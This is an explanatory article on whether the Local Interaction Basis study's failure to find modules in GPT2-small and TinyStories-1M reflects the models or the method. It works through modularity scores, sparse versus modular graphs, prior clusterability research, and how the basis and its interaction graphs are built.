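# Whether low modularity in interaction bases reflects the language models or the measurement

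## What makes a network modular, and why does the basis matter?

A neural network's modularity is the degree to which its internal parts fall into groups whose members interact strongly with one another and weakly with the rest. The idea comes from network science, which applies it to friendships, web pages and metabolic reactions. Everyone agrees that the parts of a friendship network are people, but there are endlessly many mathematically equivalent ways to divide the numbers inside a language model into parts, and the parts may form clear groups under one division but not under another.

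This difficulty makes a negative result from May 2024 hard to interpret. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) described two small language models in terms of a new set of parts and found no evidence of modules among them, although the same procedure had partly worked on toy networks. The models were OpenAI's GPT2-small and TinyStories-1M, a far smaller model trained on simple children's stories. It remains unclear whether these models lack modules or the method failed to detect them.

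### Activations, directions and features

A neural network computes in layers, each of which takes in a vector (a list of numbers) and outputs another. The vector a layer outputs for a given input is called its activation. In GPT2-small, the activation passed from one block of layers to the next has 768 numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). A neuron is one coordinate of a layer as the architecture defines it, with its own nonlinearity. A typical neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU.

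Early interpretability research treated neurons as the parts of a network. Researchers then found single neurons that respond to several kinds of thing, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) recount in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, and turned their attention to directions. A direction is any line through activation space, usually a weighted mix of many coordinates. For example, if two neurons have activations of 3 and 1, the mix that takes half of each has a value of 2. A feature is a variable the network computes with, such as whether the current word belongs to a surname. Many researchers suppose that features are directions, but this is part of the dispute, and Sharkey and colleagues concede that the field has no satisfying formal definition of a feature.

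A basis is a set of directions, one for each dimension of the space, that can be combined in exactly one way to produce any given activation. On a map, north and east form a basis, and so do north-east and north-west, because either pair can describe any displacement. A layer's neurons form one of infinitely many bases for its activations.

A network may also store more features than its layer has dimensions, which is called superposition. This works when few features are active at once. For example, three features can share a plane with their directions 120 degrees apart. When one is active at strength 1, the readout is 1 along its own direction and −½ along the other two, and a ReLU turns the negative values into zero. When two are active together at that strength, the readout for each is only ½. These directions are overcomplete, meaning there are more of them than dimensions, so no basis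 can give each of the three features its own direction. Bushnaq and colleagues knew of this possibility but tested the simpler hypothesis that features form a basis other than the neuron basis.

The Jacobian of a step is the table of derivatives that shows how much a small change in each input changes each output. If an output is the product of two inputs, its row of the Jacobian is (5, 2) when the inputs are 2 and 5, and has different values at other inputs. For a linear step, the Jacobian is the same everywhere and equals the table of weights. In an interaction graph, the nodes are directions, features or neurons, and the edge weights measure how strongly one node affects another. Such a graph can have up to 589,824 edges between two adjacent layers with 768 directions each.

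### Modules and the score Q

A module is a group of parts that interact much more with each other than with the rest of the network. *Modularity and community structure in networks* (Newman, 2006) argues that a good division into groups has fewer links between them than chance would produce. Simply minimizing the number of links between groups doesn't work, because putting every node into one group leaves no such links but reveals nothing about the network's structure. If that division is excluded, the minimum often comes from splitting off a single node.

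Newman and Girvan had already built this comparison into a score, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*. The modularity score Q is the share of edge weight that falls inside groups, minus the share that chance alone would put there. In its standard form,

Q = (1/2m) Σ (Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of nodes i and j in the same group. Here Aᵢⱼ is the weight of the edge between i and j, kᵢ is the total weight of the edges at node i, and m is the total edge weight in the graph. The term kᵢkⱼ/2m is roughly the weight one would find between i and j if every node kept its total but the edges joined up at random.

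Adding the terms up group by group gives a form that is easier to use. Every edge has two ends, and each group contributes its share of the edge weight minus the square of its share of the edge ends. Suppose a graph splits into two equal groups, with total weight a inside the groups and b between them. Each group holds half of the ends, so the chance term is ¼ + ¼ = ½, and

Q = a/(a + b) − ½.

With 90 units of weight inside groups and 10 between them, Q is 0.4. If the weight is split equally, Q is 0. Putting everything into one group also gives 0, because the share of weight inside and the share expected by chance are then both 1.

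A division into k groups can score at most 1 − 1/k (McDiarmid and Skerman, 2025, *Modularity and random graphs*), so two groups can never score above ½, even with no edges between them. A score of 0.45 is therefore close to the maximum for two groups but less than half the maximum for twenty. A graph's modularity is the highest Q of any possible division. Large graphs have too many divisions to check, so researchers use community detection algorithms such as Leiden, which search for a high-scoring division but may not find the best one.

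### One computation in two bases

Suppose one step in a network has two inputs and two outputs, and it passes the first number on unchanged and triples the second. Its weight matrix is diag(1, 3), with 1 and 3 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its graph has two separate channels and is about as modular as a graph can be.

Now describe the same step along axes turned by 45 degrees. In place of x₁ and x₂, use u = (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ + x₂)/√2, and do the same for the outputs. The step becomes

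u′ = 2u − v
v′ = −u + 2v,

a table with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2). Every output now depends on every input. The computation has not changed at all: the input (0, 1) still comes out as (0, 3). But the graph has gone from two edges to four, and Q falls with it. Group each input with its own output, and take the size of each entry as the edge weight. In the original axes all the weight lies inside the groups, and the heavier channel holds three quarters of the edge ends, so Q = 1 − (1/16 + 9/16) ≈ 0.38. In the turned axes the weight is 4 inside and 2 between, and Q = 4/6 − ½ ≈ 0.17.

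Investigating a trained network is usually like seeing the rotated version first. Someone who starts there sees four edges, has no reason to suspect two channels, and must find the right angle to discover them.

The singular value decomposition makes the weight matrix of any single linear step diagonal by using one basis for the inputs and another for the outputs. A search for separate channels in one linear step will therefore always succeed. The search becomes a real test when the step is nonlinear, because the Jacobian then differs from input to input and there may be no pair of bases that makes all of the Jacobians diagonal. Several steps make the search harder still, because a basis for a layer that works for the step into it may not work for the step out of it.

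There is also a positive reason to think that a change of description can simplify a trained network. Many different settings of the weights compute the same function, and *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how to use this freedom to remove interactions. Suppose that on all the training data a third neuron's activation equals the sum of the activations of the first two. We can then add the third neuron's outgoing weights to those of each of the other two and disconnect it without changing what the next layer receives on that data.

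Bushnaq and colleagues prove a general version for fully connected ReLU networks, covering both linear dependence of this kind and neurons that are active on exactly the same inputs. They show that some description of the network has at least one non-interacting pair of directions in adjacent layers for each degree of freedom that these redundancies leave in the weights. The theorem does not show whether the remaining interactions fall into groups.

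### Sparse graphs and modular graphs

A graph is sparse when few of its possible links exist, and modular when its links are concentrated within groups of nodes. Neither property implies the other. For example, a graph made of two groups of 500 nodes, with every possible link inside each group and none between them, contains about half of all possible links, so it is not sparse. Its modularity score is ½, the maximum for two groups.

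A random graph with three links per node is the reverse case, because it is sparse but has no well-separated groups. With 1,000 nodes, it has 1,500 of a possible 499,500 links, or 0.3%. Lichev and Mitsche (2020) proved in *On the minimum bisection of random 3-regular graphs* that, when the number of nodes n is large, the best way of cutting such a graph into equal halves almost certainly severs between 0.103n and 0.140n links. That is 103 to 140 links for 1,000 nodes, and more than 100,000 for a million. If the graph were instead two modules joined by a dozen links, the cut would stay at a dozen however large the modules grew. Smaller groups are not well separated either. *Lower bounds for the isoperimetric numbers of random regular graphs* (2013) reports a bound by Kostochka and Melnikov under which any group of up to half the nodes has at least about one outgoing link for every five nodes.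 Mathematicians call sparse graphs that are hard to cut expanders.

Q alone is a poor guide to this difference. The best split of the random graph into halves still keeps 91 to 93% of the links inside the halves, which gives a Q of about 0.41 to 0.43 out of a maximum of 0.5. If the search can also choose the number of groups, McDiarmid and Skerman put the best score for a random graph between 0.667 and 0.790. Random graphs can score this high because the search picks its groups after the links are in place, and when links are few, it has many ways to draw boundaries that cross few of them.

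Sparseness alone therefore raises the modularity score. McDiarmid and Skerman (2016), in *Modularity of regular and treelike graphs*, ran two search algorithms on random graphs of 10,000 nodes and recorded the higher score. It was about 0.68 with three links per node, 0.39 with six and 0.26 with twelve. A graph in which every node links to every other has a maximum score of 0.

A high Q is evidence of modules only if it exceeds the best Q of an equally sparse random graph. Comparing it with a random grouping of the same graph is too easy a test, because random groupings have a negative Q on average and almost any search will find a better one. A change of basis can also raise Q by making the interactions in a network sparser, without revealing any modules.

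### Four readings of the negative result

Bushnaq and colleagues drew their interaction graphs in one basis and used one score to look for modules. Their results have four possible interpretations, and more than one may be true.

- The language models are densely interdependent, and no choice of parts would separate them into modules.
- The models have modules that some basis would show, but the procedure built the wrong one, like the axes turned by 45 degrees.
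- The basis is good enough, and the graph measure missed the modules because of how it weighted the edges or searched for groups.
- The modules exist only among sparse features in superposition, which outnumber the directions of any basis.

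## Why were language models expected to be modular?

How strong the evidence must be to show that language models are densely interdependent depends partly on how likely modules seemed beforehand. By May 2024, the reasons to expect modules came from biology, experiments on image networks and a mathematical argument about training. An earlier search for them in language models had found little.

Bushnaq and colleagues cite two explanations for why living things are so modular. Clune and colleagues proposed in 2013 that connections use resources, so evolution favours organisms that economize on them. Kashtan and Alon proposed in 2005 that environments change in modular ways, and that modular organisms cope with such changes more easily. It isn't obvious that either pressure acts on a language model. In a network, connecting distant neurons takes no more resources than connecting nearby ones,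 although weight decay, a common penalty in training, discourages large weights. When Liu and colleagues wanted more modular networks in 2023, they added a penalty on connections to the training.

### Clusterable weights in image networks

Daniel Filan and colleagues looked for modules in networks that classify images. They treated neurons as nodes in a graph and the sizes of the weights between them as edge weights. In *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), they pruned the networks by deleting the smallest weights and used an algorithm to divide the neurons into four groups.

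They scored each division by its normalized cut, or n-cut, which is lower for more modular networks. The n-cut adds up, over all the groups, the share of the members' edge weight that leads out of their group. Four groups with no links between them score 0, and four equal groups chosen at random score about 3.

For comparison, the researchers made 320 copies of each trained network and shuffled the weights within each layer. Each copy has the same number of zeros and the same spread of weights as the original, so sparseness alone cannot explain a difference between them. A network whose weights were in no special order would be more modular than all 320 copies about once in 321 tries.

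The team trained ten networks on each dataset. Every network trained on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) was more modular than all of its shuffled copies. The same was true of about two thirds of the networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), but only one in ten of those trained on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). Training had often arranged the weights into groups, but the groups were weak, and the researchers described the networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

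A fuller version of the work followed in 2021. *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (Filan, 2024) restates its main result that trained networks are typically more clusterable than networks with fresh random weights, and often more clusterable than networks with the same weights in random order. Filan also tested whether the groups had distinct functions by checking how much the network's performance depended on each group and whether its neurons responded to the same features of the input. Some but not all groups passed these tests. *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Hod and colleagues, 2022) reports that image classifiers up to the scale of ImageNet, a database of over a million photographs, are often highly clusterable.

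### The search in Meta's OPT models

In *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models* (September 2022), Nicky Pochinkov asked the same question about two of Meta's language models, OPT-125M and OPT-2.7B. They have 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters and nearly the same design as OpenAI's GPT models. Pochinkov decided against graph scores because attention, the part of the model that moves information between tokens, has no natural graph, and it was unclear even how large such a graph should be.

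One test for modules was to look for a bottleneck. If a module passes little information about its computation to the rest of the network, the output at that point can change in only a few independent ways, and the Jacobian has few nonzero singular values. The attention blocks showed no clear bottleneck. The dense layers did, with about 1,240 nonzero singular values for an input of two tokens, but this is weak evidence of a module. A ReLU layer can lose directions simply because the neurons that are off for a given input pass nothing on.

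Pochinkov also compared the models' activations on ten texts: four articles from the news site Vox, three machine learning papers and three pieces of code. He took activations from ten positions in each text and measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Nearly all the activations were similar in the first layers, then became less similar over the next few. Late in the smaller model, activations from texts of the same kind became more similar again. This was clearest for the machine learning papers and the code from the Linux kernel, while activations from the Vox articles showed little similarity to each other.

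A network with no modules could also produce similar activations on different machine learning papers, because the papers share a vocabulary. Similar activations therefore do not show that different kinds of text use different parts of the model. Pochinkov reported no strong evidence for or against modularity.

A comment on *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models* pointed out that graph scores can be misleading even for simple networks. If two neurons carry nearly opposite signals, a third neuron that reads both with positive weights receives almost no net input, yet the graph shows two strong connections. The commenter suggested describing each layer in a basis of orthogonal features, which would rule out this cancellation. The local interaction basis was a later attempt at such a description.

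Other work found specialization in language models. In a follow-up, *LLM Modularity*, Pochinkov tried to prune away a model's ability to code while keeping its other abilities, and achieved a separation of roughly 65 to 75%. *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (2023) identified groups of neurons that each serve a particular function, and showed that disturbing a group significantly affects its function. But specialized groups can interact heavily with the rest of the network.

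### Why free parameters might favour modules

*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape*, by Bushnaq and colleagues, gives a more general reason to expect modules. It argues that training favours solutions whose parameters can vary in many ways without changing what the network does, and that modular networks tend to have more of this freedom. The second claim needs an argument, because although one can often change the inside of a module without changing its output, the same is true of a network that consists of one large module.

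Their measure of freedom comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed. For a given solution, V(ε) is the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss (the error that training reduces) is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. For example, with a single parameter w and a loss of w², the settings with a loss below ε run from −√ε to √ε, so the volume is 2√ε and λ is ½. A parameter with no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. In simple cases like this, 2λ is the number of parameters that affect the loss, and Bushnaq and colleagues call 2λ the effective parameter count.

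Solutions with a smaller λ take up more room. For an idealized Bayesian learner that has seen n data points, the probability of a solution with loss L is roughly proportional to

e^(−nL) · n^(−λ).

If two solutions have the same loss but learning coefficients of 1 and 1.5, a million data points favour the one with the smaller coefficient by about 1,000 to 1.

Two networks can have the same training loss while making different mistakes. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore replaced the training loss with a behavioural loss, the mean squared difference between the outputs of the altered network and the original on the training data. This is zero only when the two networks agree on all of that data. They also measured λ at a small fixed ε, so that changes with a negligible effect count as free. How to choose ε remains an open problem.

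### When free directions interfere

Free directions add up only if moving along one leaves the others free. Suppose a network has three parameters and its loss is

L = w₁².

At the minimum, w₁ is 0, while w₂ and w₃ can take any values. The settings with zero loss form a plane, so there are two free directions and the effective parameter count is 1.

Now suppose that there are two parameters, both at 0, and that

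L = w₁²w₂².

Moving w₁ to 1 costs nothing, and neither does moving w₂ to 1, but moving both raises the loss to 1. The settings with zero loss form a cross made of the two axes. If both parameters range from −1 to 1, the area with a loss below ε is

V(ε) = 4√ε · (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)).

The logarithm grows too slowly to change the exponent, so λ is ½ and the effective parameter count is again 1. Each parameter looks free by itself, but together they provide only one degree of freedom. This can't be detected from second derivatives, since all of them are zero at the starting point.

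A tiny network can have exactly this loss. Suppose it multiplies its input x by w₁ and then by w₂, and both weights start at 0, so it initially outputs 0 for every input. If x² averages 1, the behavioural loss is w₁²w₂². The two weights interfere because the signal passes through both.

### Two modules with a few shared variables

Parameters in disconnected modules cannot interfere in this way. If modules M₁ and M₂ read different inputs, produce different outputs and have no links between them, the behavioural loss is the sum of one term that depends only on M₁'s parameters and another that depends only on M₂'s. The modules' degrees of freedom therefore add, so if M₁ has 30 and M₂ has 20, the network has 50.

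Real modules would have to communicate, so Bushnaq and colleagues let M₂ read a few variables computed inside M₁, which they call mediating variables. Some changes to M₁ leave its own output alone but alter a mediating variable, and so disturb M₂. Only changes that preserve every mediating variable are certain not to interfere with M₂. To count them, the researchers added a penalty to M₁'s loss:

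constrained loss of M₁ = loss of M₁ + mean squared changes in the mediating variables.

The effective parameter count of the whole network is then the count for this constrained loss plus the count for M₂. Each additional mediating variable can remove some of M₁'s degrees of freedom. If each removed two, the total of 50 would fall to 44 with three mediating variables and to 30 with ten. Weak links remove fewer, according to a logarithmic rule that the team later used to weight its interaction graphs.

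Other things being equal, networks whose parts share few variables should therefore have more freedom, and training should tend to find them. The parts here are groups of directions, so the modules may not be visible among neurons.

### What the argument leaves open

The calculation holds the parameters that link the modules fixed, at zero if the modules are disconnected and at their trained values otherwise. Letting these parameters vary could add more free directions, which could interfere with those inside the modules. Bushnaq and colleagues did not calculate how much this would contribute, and they concede that they cannot confidently say that networks with more separate modules have lower effective parameter counts overall.

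Modular solutions with a low loss may also not exist, or non-modular ones may be far more common. In the formula for the Bayesian learner, a loss that is lower by 0.001 makes up for about 145 extra effective parameters with a million data points, and for nearly 870,000 with ten billion. If dense connections lowered a language model's loss even slightly, the gain could outweigh a large increase in effective parameters.

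Dense connections may well help a network predict language. The simplest case in the argument has two modules with separate inputs and outputs, whereas a language model has to combine grammar, topic and earlier names into one prediction of the next token. Bushnaq and colleagues knew of no compelling reason why non-modular networks should have lower effective parameter counts, but training could still favor such networks if they had a lower loss.

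Singular learning theory also matches actual training only loosely. It describes a Bayesian learner, while developers train language models by gradient descent and often stop before reaching a minimum. The learner in the theory favours solutions with more freedom in the training loss, but the argument about modules is based on freedom in the behavioural loss, and there can be less of that freedom.

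### How surprising is a negative result?

The case for expecting clear modules in language models was weak. The experiments on image networks made it plausible that a trained language model would be somewhat more modular than a shuffled copy of itself, but those networks were far from cleanly divided. The theory gave a reason to expect training to favour modules, but did not show how strong the effect would be or whether other effects would cancel it.

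Bushnaq and colleagues had hoped that the new basis would make interactions sparser and more modular, but they had no proof that it would in a nonlinear network. They published the theory in the same month as the experiments, and the theory paper's conclusion already mentions the negative result.

Failing to find modules is therefore only mildly surprising. Dense interdependence was a realistic possibility from the start, so the failure does not by itself suggest that the method was faulty.

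## How does the local interaction basis turn a network into a graph?

The local interaction basis (LIB) is a basis for each layer of a network, which Bushnaq and colleagues built from the layer's activations on a dataset and the Jacobians from that layer to the next. They measured how strongly each direction in one layer affects each direction in the next, and drew the results as a graph. As a baseline, they made the same measurements in the PCA basis, which consists of the directions along which activations vary most.

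The method treats a network as a chain in which each layer depends only on the layer before it. It also requires each step to turn an input of zero into an output of zero. Biases, the constants that a layer adds to its results, break this rule. The method therefore gives every layer an extra coordinate that always equals 1 and turns each bias into a weight on that coordinate, which leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. For example, a neuron that computes 2x + 3 now multiplies x by 2 and the constant 1 by 3, then adds the results.

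### Whitening the activations

The first stage uses only the activations. It subtracts each layer's average activation, then uses PCA to find the direction in which the activations vary most, the direction at right angles to it in which they vary next most, and so on. Coordinates along these directions, called principal components, are uncorrelated.

Some directions may have no variance, for example because one neuron's activation always equals the sum of two others. The procedure drops these directions. The default threshold is 10⁻¹⁵, so a direction that varies even slightly stays in. The procedure then whitens the remaining coordinates, which means dividing each one by its standard deviation to give it a variance of 1.

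Whitening gives directions that vary a lot the same variance as directions that barely vary. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape*, by Bushnaq and colleagues, explains that this is useful because coordinates that are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1 stay that way under any rotation. The second stage can therefore choose its rotation from the Jacobians alone, without bringing the correlations back. Whitening also preserves the information about scale by moving it into the derivatives. For example, dividing a coordinate by 10 makes the next layer's derivatives with respect to it 10 times larger.

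### Aligning the axes with the Jacobians

The second stage finds the directions that matter most to the next layer. For each input in the dataset, the Jacobian has one row for each direction in the next layer and one column for each whitened coordinate in the current layer. The procedure stacks the Jacobians for all inputs vertically. With 1,000 inputs and 60 directions in each layer, the stack has 60,000 rows and 60 columns.

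The right singular vectors of this stack are 60 orthogonal directions in the current layer. A small nudge along the first changes the next layer more, in root-mean-square terms over the dataset, than a nudge of the same size in any other direction. The second has the largest effect among directions orthogonal to the first, and so on. The singular values measure the size of these effects.

Storing the whole stack is unnecessary. One can average the products

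M = mean over inputs x of J(x)ᵀ J(x),

which in this example gives a table of only 60 by 60. Its eigenvectors are the right singular vectors, and its eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values, apart from a constant factor for the size of the dataset. The procedure rotates the activations to the eigenvectors, drops those with eigenvalues near zero, and multiplies each remaining coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue. This removes directions that vary but have no effect on the next layer, which PCA would keep.

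The two-channel step from the first section shows this at work. In the turned axes it was

u′ = 2u − v
v′ = −u + 2v.

Suppose that u and v are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, so they are already white. The step is linear, so its Jacobian is the same at every input, and M has rows (5, −4) and (−4, 5). Its eigenvectors are (u + v)/√2, with eigenvalue 1, and (v − u)/√2, with eigenvalue 9. These are the original coordinates x₁ and x₂. Multiplying them by the square roots of their eigenvalues gives x₁ and 3x₂, which are the two outputs in the original axes. PCA finds the same axes on the output side, because the outputs x₁ and 3x₂ are uncorrelated and have different variances. With both sides in these axes, the graph has two edges again instead of four.

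*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape* shows that LIB also makes every step diagonal at once in a chain of any number of linear steps. In a nonlinear network, however, a single rotation has to work for many different Jacobians. The team guessed that stacking the Jacobians would be the best compromise, based on a method for decomposing tables with more than two dimensions.

### Working backwards from the output

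The Jacobians depend on the coordinates of both the current layer and the next, so the procedure starts at the last layer and works backwards. The last layer has no next layer, so its basis is plain PCA, which centres and rotates the activations without rescaling them. At each earlier layer, the procedure applies both stages, using Jacobians to the coordinates it has just chosen for the next layer.

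In formulas, the new coordinates of an activation f are f̂ = Cf, where

C = Λ^(1/2) V D^(−1/2) U H.

The factors act on the activation from right to left:

- H subtracts the average activation. The constant coordinate makes this possible with a matrix.
- U rotates the result to the principal components.
- D is a diagonal table of the variances along these components, and D^(−1/2) divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Where the variance is zero, the entry is set at zero instead, which drops the direction.
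- V rotates the whitened activation to the right singular vectors of the Jacobians.
- Λ is a diagonal table of the eigenvalues of M, and Λ^(1/2) multiplies each coordinate by the size of its effect on the next layer.

Two equations in the paper's appendix have V and Λ^(1/2) in the opposite order, but the paper's pseudocode uses the order given here. The scaling has to come after the rotation because each eigenvalue belongs to one of the new directions.

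The scaling also affects the bases of earlier layers. If the procedure multiplies a coordinate in the next layer by 10, the effect of a nudge on that coordinate contributes 100 times as much to M. A direction that the procedure has dropped from the next layer contributes nothing. So although each Jacobian reaches only one layer ahead, information about what affects the output passes back through all the layers.

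The basis does not depend on the coordinates first used to describe a layer. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape* shows that the directions are the same, apart from their signs, unless two eigenvalues of M are equal. In the two-channel example, starting from the turned axes gives the same graph as starting from the original ones.

Like any basis, LIB cannot give separate directions to features in superposition. Bushnaq and colleagues accepted this limit partly because they wanted to try an approach that did not depend on the same assumptions as other research in the field.

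For GPT2-small, the team ran the first stage on 51 million tokens and the second on only 512,000, which took about 24 hours on A100 GPUs. For TinyStories-1M, the second stage used 10 million tokens, about 20 times as many.

### How heavy is an edge?

The nodes of the graph are the new directions, and each edge joins a direction in one layer to a direction in the next. The edge's weight could simply be the average derivative, but a derivative describes only small changes around one activation. Bushnaq and colleagues used integrated gradients, a method for dividing an output among the inputs that produced it. The method scales the whole activation up from zero to its actual value and averages the derivative along the way. On input x, the share of direction j in the value of direction i in the next layer is

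Aᵢⱼ(x) = fⱼ(x) ∫₀¹ (∂Fᵢ/∂zⱼ at z = αf(x)) dα,

where F is the function that leads from one layer to the next. This share is called an attribution.

Suppose again that an output is the product of two inputs, here with values 2 and 5. The derivative with respect to the first input rises steadily from 0 to 5 as the activation scales up from zero to its actual value, so its average is 2.5. Multiplying this average by the input's value gives an attribution of 5. The second input has an average derivative of 1, so its attribution is also 5. The two attributions add up to the output, 10. Using the derivatives at the actual activation instead of the averages would give a sum of 20.

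Attributions always add up to the output in this way if an input of zero gives an output of zero, which is one reason the method turns biases into weights. With ReLU neurons, this change also makes the integral unnecessary. Scaling the activation up or down no longer switches any neuron on or off, so the derivative is constant along the whole path. GPT2-small uses GELU, a smoother function similar to ReLU, for which the derivative is only approximately constant. The researchers found the approximation good enough to use throughout.

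To get one weight for each edge, they combined the attributions over the dataset by root mean square:

Eᵢⱼ = √(mean over x of Aᵢⱼ(x)²).

An edge's weight is the root mean square of its attributions across inputs, so positive and negative attributions don't cancel. If an attribution is 3 on half of the inputs and −3 on the other half, the weight is 3, whereas an ordinary average would be 0. An edge with an attribution of 10 on one input in a hundred and 0 on the rest gets a weight of 1, the same as an edge with an attribution of 1 on every input.

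In a transformer, the design behind GPT models, a direction has a separate value at each token, and its value at one token can affect the next layer at later tokens. For each output token, the researchers summed the attributions to one direction across all input tokens and squared the sum. They then averaged these squares over output tokens and sequences and took the square root. Because they summed before squaring, contributions from different input tokens can still cancel.

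Rescaling a direction does not change its outgoing edges, because the derivatives change in inverse proportion, but it does rescale all its incoming edges. The last factor in C therefore makes edges heavier when they lead to directions that matter to the following layer. In the two-channel example, the edges have weights of 1 and 3, as they did in the original axes.

### Cutting edges

A graph of this kind usually has some weight on almost every edge, so counting edges is a poor measure of how sparse the interactions are. Bushnaq and colleagues instead used a test they called edge ablation, which counts how many edges the network needs to keep its performance.

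To cut the edge from direction j to direction i, they computed the next layer twice, once with j set to zero and once with j unchanged. They took the value of i from the first computation and the values of all the other directions from the second, then ran the rest of the network on the combined result, so j kept its influence on everything except i. Since the first stage centred the activations, setting j to zero replaces it with its average over the dataset.

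Cutting many edges works the same way, but each direction in the next layer may lose a different set of inputs and so need its own computation. If the next layer has 768 directions, one set of cuts can require 768 computations.

There are too many possible sets of cuts to test them all, so the researchers sorted the edges by weight and removed the lightest first. They used a bisection search to find how many to remove. The search first removes half of the edges, then tries a larger or smaller number depending on whether performance stays within a set limit. This typically took 10 to 20 rounds. Even with 589,824 edges, 20 halvings are enough to narrow the range to a single number.

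The search removes the lightest edges first, on the assumption that heavier edges matter more. Suppose that a layer has three edges with weights of 5, 3 and 1, and that the network's performance depends only on the lightest. Performance falls as soon as the search removes that edge, so the search counts all three as necessary, although one would be enough. The count is therefore an upper limit on the number of edges the network needs. A wrong ordering could also affect LIB and PCA differently, which would distort the comparison between them.

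The combined activations may also be unlike any that a real input would produce, which could make later layers respond in unusual ways. The researchers acknowledged this risk but pointed out that such interventions are common and seem to work in practice.

Edge ablation measures only sparseness, so the team looked for modules by applying the Leiden algorithm and a version of the score Q to the logarithms of the edge weights.

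### Turning a transformer into a chain

In the transformer GPT2-small, a vector of 768 numbers for each token, called the residual stream, runs through all 12 blocks. Each block contains an attention layer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token separately. Both read from the residual stream and add their results to it, so information can bypass any attention layer or MLP.

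A graph that left out the residual stream's path around components such as attention would miss many of the ways early layers affect later ones, so Bushnaq and colleagues included the stream at every step. Just before the attention layer, for example, they joined the input to attention and the stream that goes around it into a single vector, then changed the basis. Each layer of the graph therefore contains everything that later layers can depend on, as the method requires.

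Layer norm needed special treatment. GPT-2 applies it before each attention layer and each MLP to keep the numbers at a similar scale. It divides the vector by a quantity that depends on the variance of its entries, so every input affects every output. In a graph, this would connect each of the 768 directions to all the others and could hide any modules.

The researchers split the operation into two steps. The first calculates the variance and adds it to the residual stream as an extra node, which they left out of the change of basis. The second uses the variance to normalize the other coordinates. At best, each direction then has two edges in each step, one to its own continuation and one to or from the variance. That makes four edges per direction, or about 3,000 in total, compared with up to 589,824 if the operation were a single step.

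In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Khara and colleagues (2025) later removed layer norm from GPT-2 models up to the size of GPT-2 XL. A graph of a model without layer norm would not need a variance node.

### Saving computation with random signs

Jacobians take a lot of compute in a transformer because each token can affect itself and every later token. In a sequence of 1,024 tokens, this makes 524,800 pairs of positions. But M and the edge weights depend only on sums of squares over the output positions, which take little compute to estimate.

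Suppose the derivatives at two output positions are 3 and 4, so the sum of their squares is 25. If we give each one a random sign and add them, the result is ±7 or ±1. Its square is therefore 49 or 1, which average to 25. The same is true for any number of positions, because the cross terms cancel on average and leave only the squares.

One backward pass through the step can compute such a signed sum, however many positions the sum covers, so computing time grows in proportion to the length of the sequence rather than its square. The researchers drew one set of random signs for each sequence and relied on the size of the dataset to average out the errors. With spare computing time, adding new sequences was always better than drawing more signs for the old ones.

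The method computes the basis exactly across an MLP, because each output depends only on the input at the same token, so there are no cross terms. Across attention layers, the researchers found that the error was typically small compared with the error from using a limited dataset. They also tried random signs for the next layer's directions, but this gave large errors, so they handled the directions one at a time.

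### Where the nodes lie

The appendix names six layers in each block of a language model. The table lists them in order, with the step that leads from each to the next.

| Layer | Position | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| ln1 | Start of the block | Calculate the variance |
| ln1_out | Between the halves of the first layer norm | Normalize |
| attn_in | Before attention | Attention |
| ln2 | After attention | Calculate the variance |
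| ln2_out | Between the halves of the second layer norm | Normalize |
| mlp_in | Before the MLP | The whole MLP, up to the start of the next block |

None of these layers lies inside the MLP. In GPT2-small, the MLP expands 768 numbers per token to 3,072, one for each hidden neuron, and then reduces them back to 768. Modular's *Feed-forward network (MLP)* explains that the 3,072 numbers exist only inside the MLP. The graph that Bushnaq and colleagues show for the sixth block is consistent with this, since it has six sets of edges, of which four are for the two layer norms, one is for attention and one is for the MLP.

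The hidden neurons, and any other directions at that point in the network, are therefore not nodes and cannot belong to a module. They affect the graph only through the edges between the MLP's input and its output. Two groups of hidden neurons that do unrelated jobs can still appear as separate groups of edges if they read from and write to different directions, but if they share the same directions, their effects merge into the same edges.

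Among the toy networks, the small image classifiers have graph layers at the input, at both sets of hidden neurons and at the output, so each set of edges covers a single layer of weights. The small transformer that adds numbers has graph layers before and after the MLP, as the language models do.

The mathematics works for any series of layers in which each layer contains everything the later ones depend on, so where to place the layers was a choice. Bushnaq and colleagues recommended placing them close together, for example after every attention layer and every MLP. The documentation of their code, *rib (LIB)*, describes building the graph around arbitrary sections of a language model.

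### Other versions of the basis

*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape* originally proposed a global interaction basis. It differs from the local one only in the second stage, which uses the Jacobians from each layer to the final layer in place of those to the next layer:

M = mean over inputs x of J_final(x)ᵀ J_final(x).

A direction then comes first if it has a large effect on the network's output, whatever it does to the next layer.

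The global version follows more directly from the theory of free parameters. The second derivatives of the behavioural loss around a trained network show which small changes to the weights matter, but they form a very large table. Bushnaq and colleagues simplified it by assuming that activations and gradients are independent of each other and that layers can be treated separately. This reduces the table to two small ones for each layer, one built from activations and the other from gradients of the final output. The global basis makes both the activation table and M diagonal, where M carries those gradients back to the current layer. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that both assumptions are strong.

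The local version replaces the gradients to the output with gradients to the next layer, to make the interactions between neighbouring layers sparser. It also needs less computation. The team tried both versions on the addition transformer and TinyStories-1M, got similar results, and used the local version for the main experiments.

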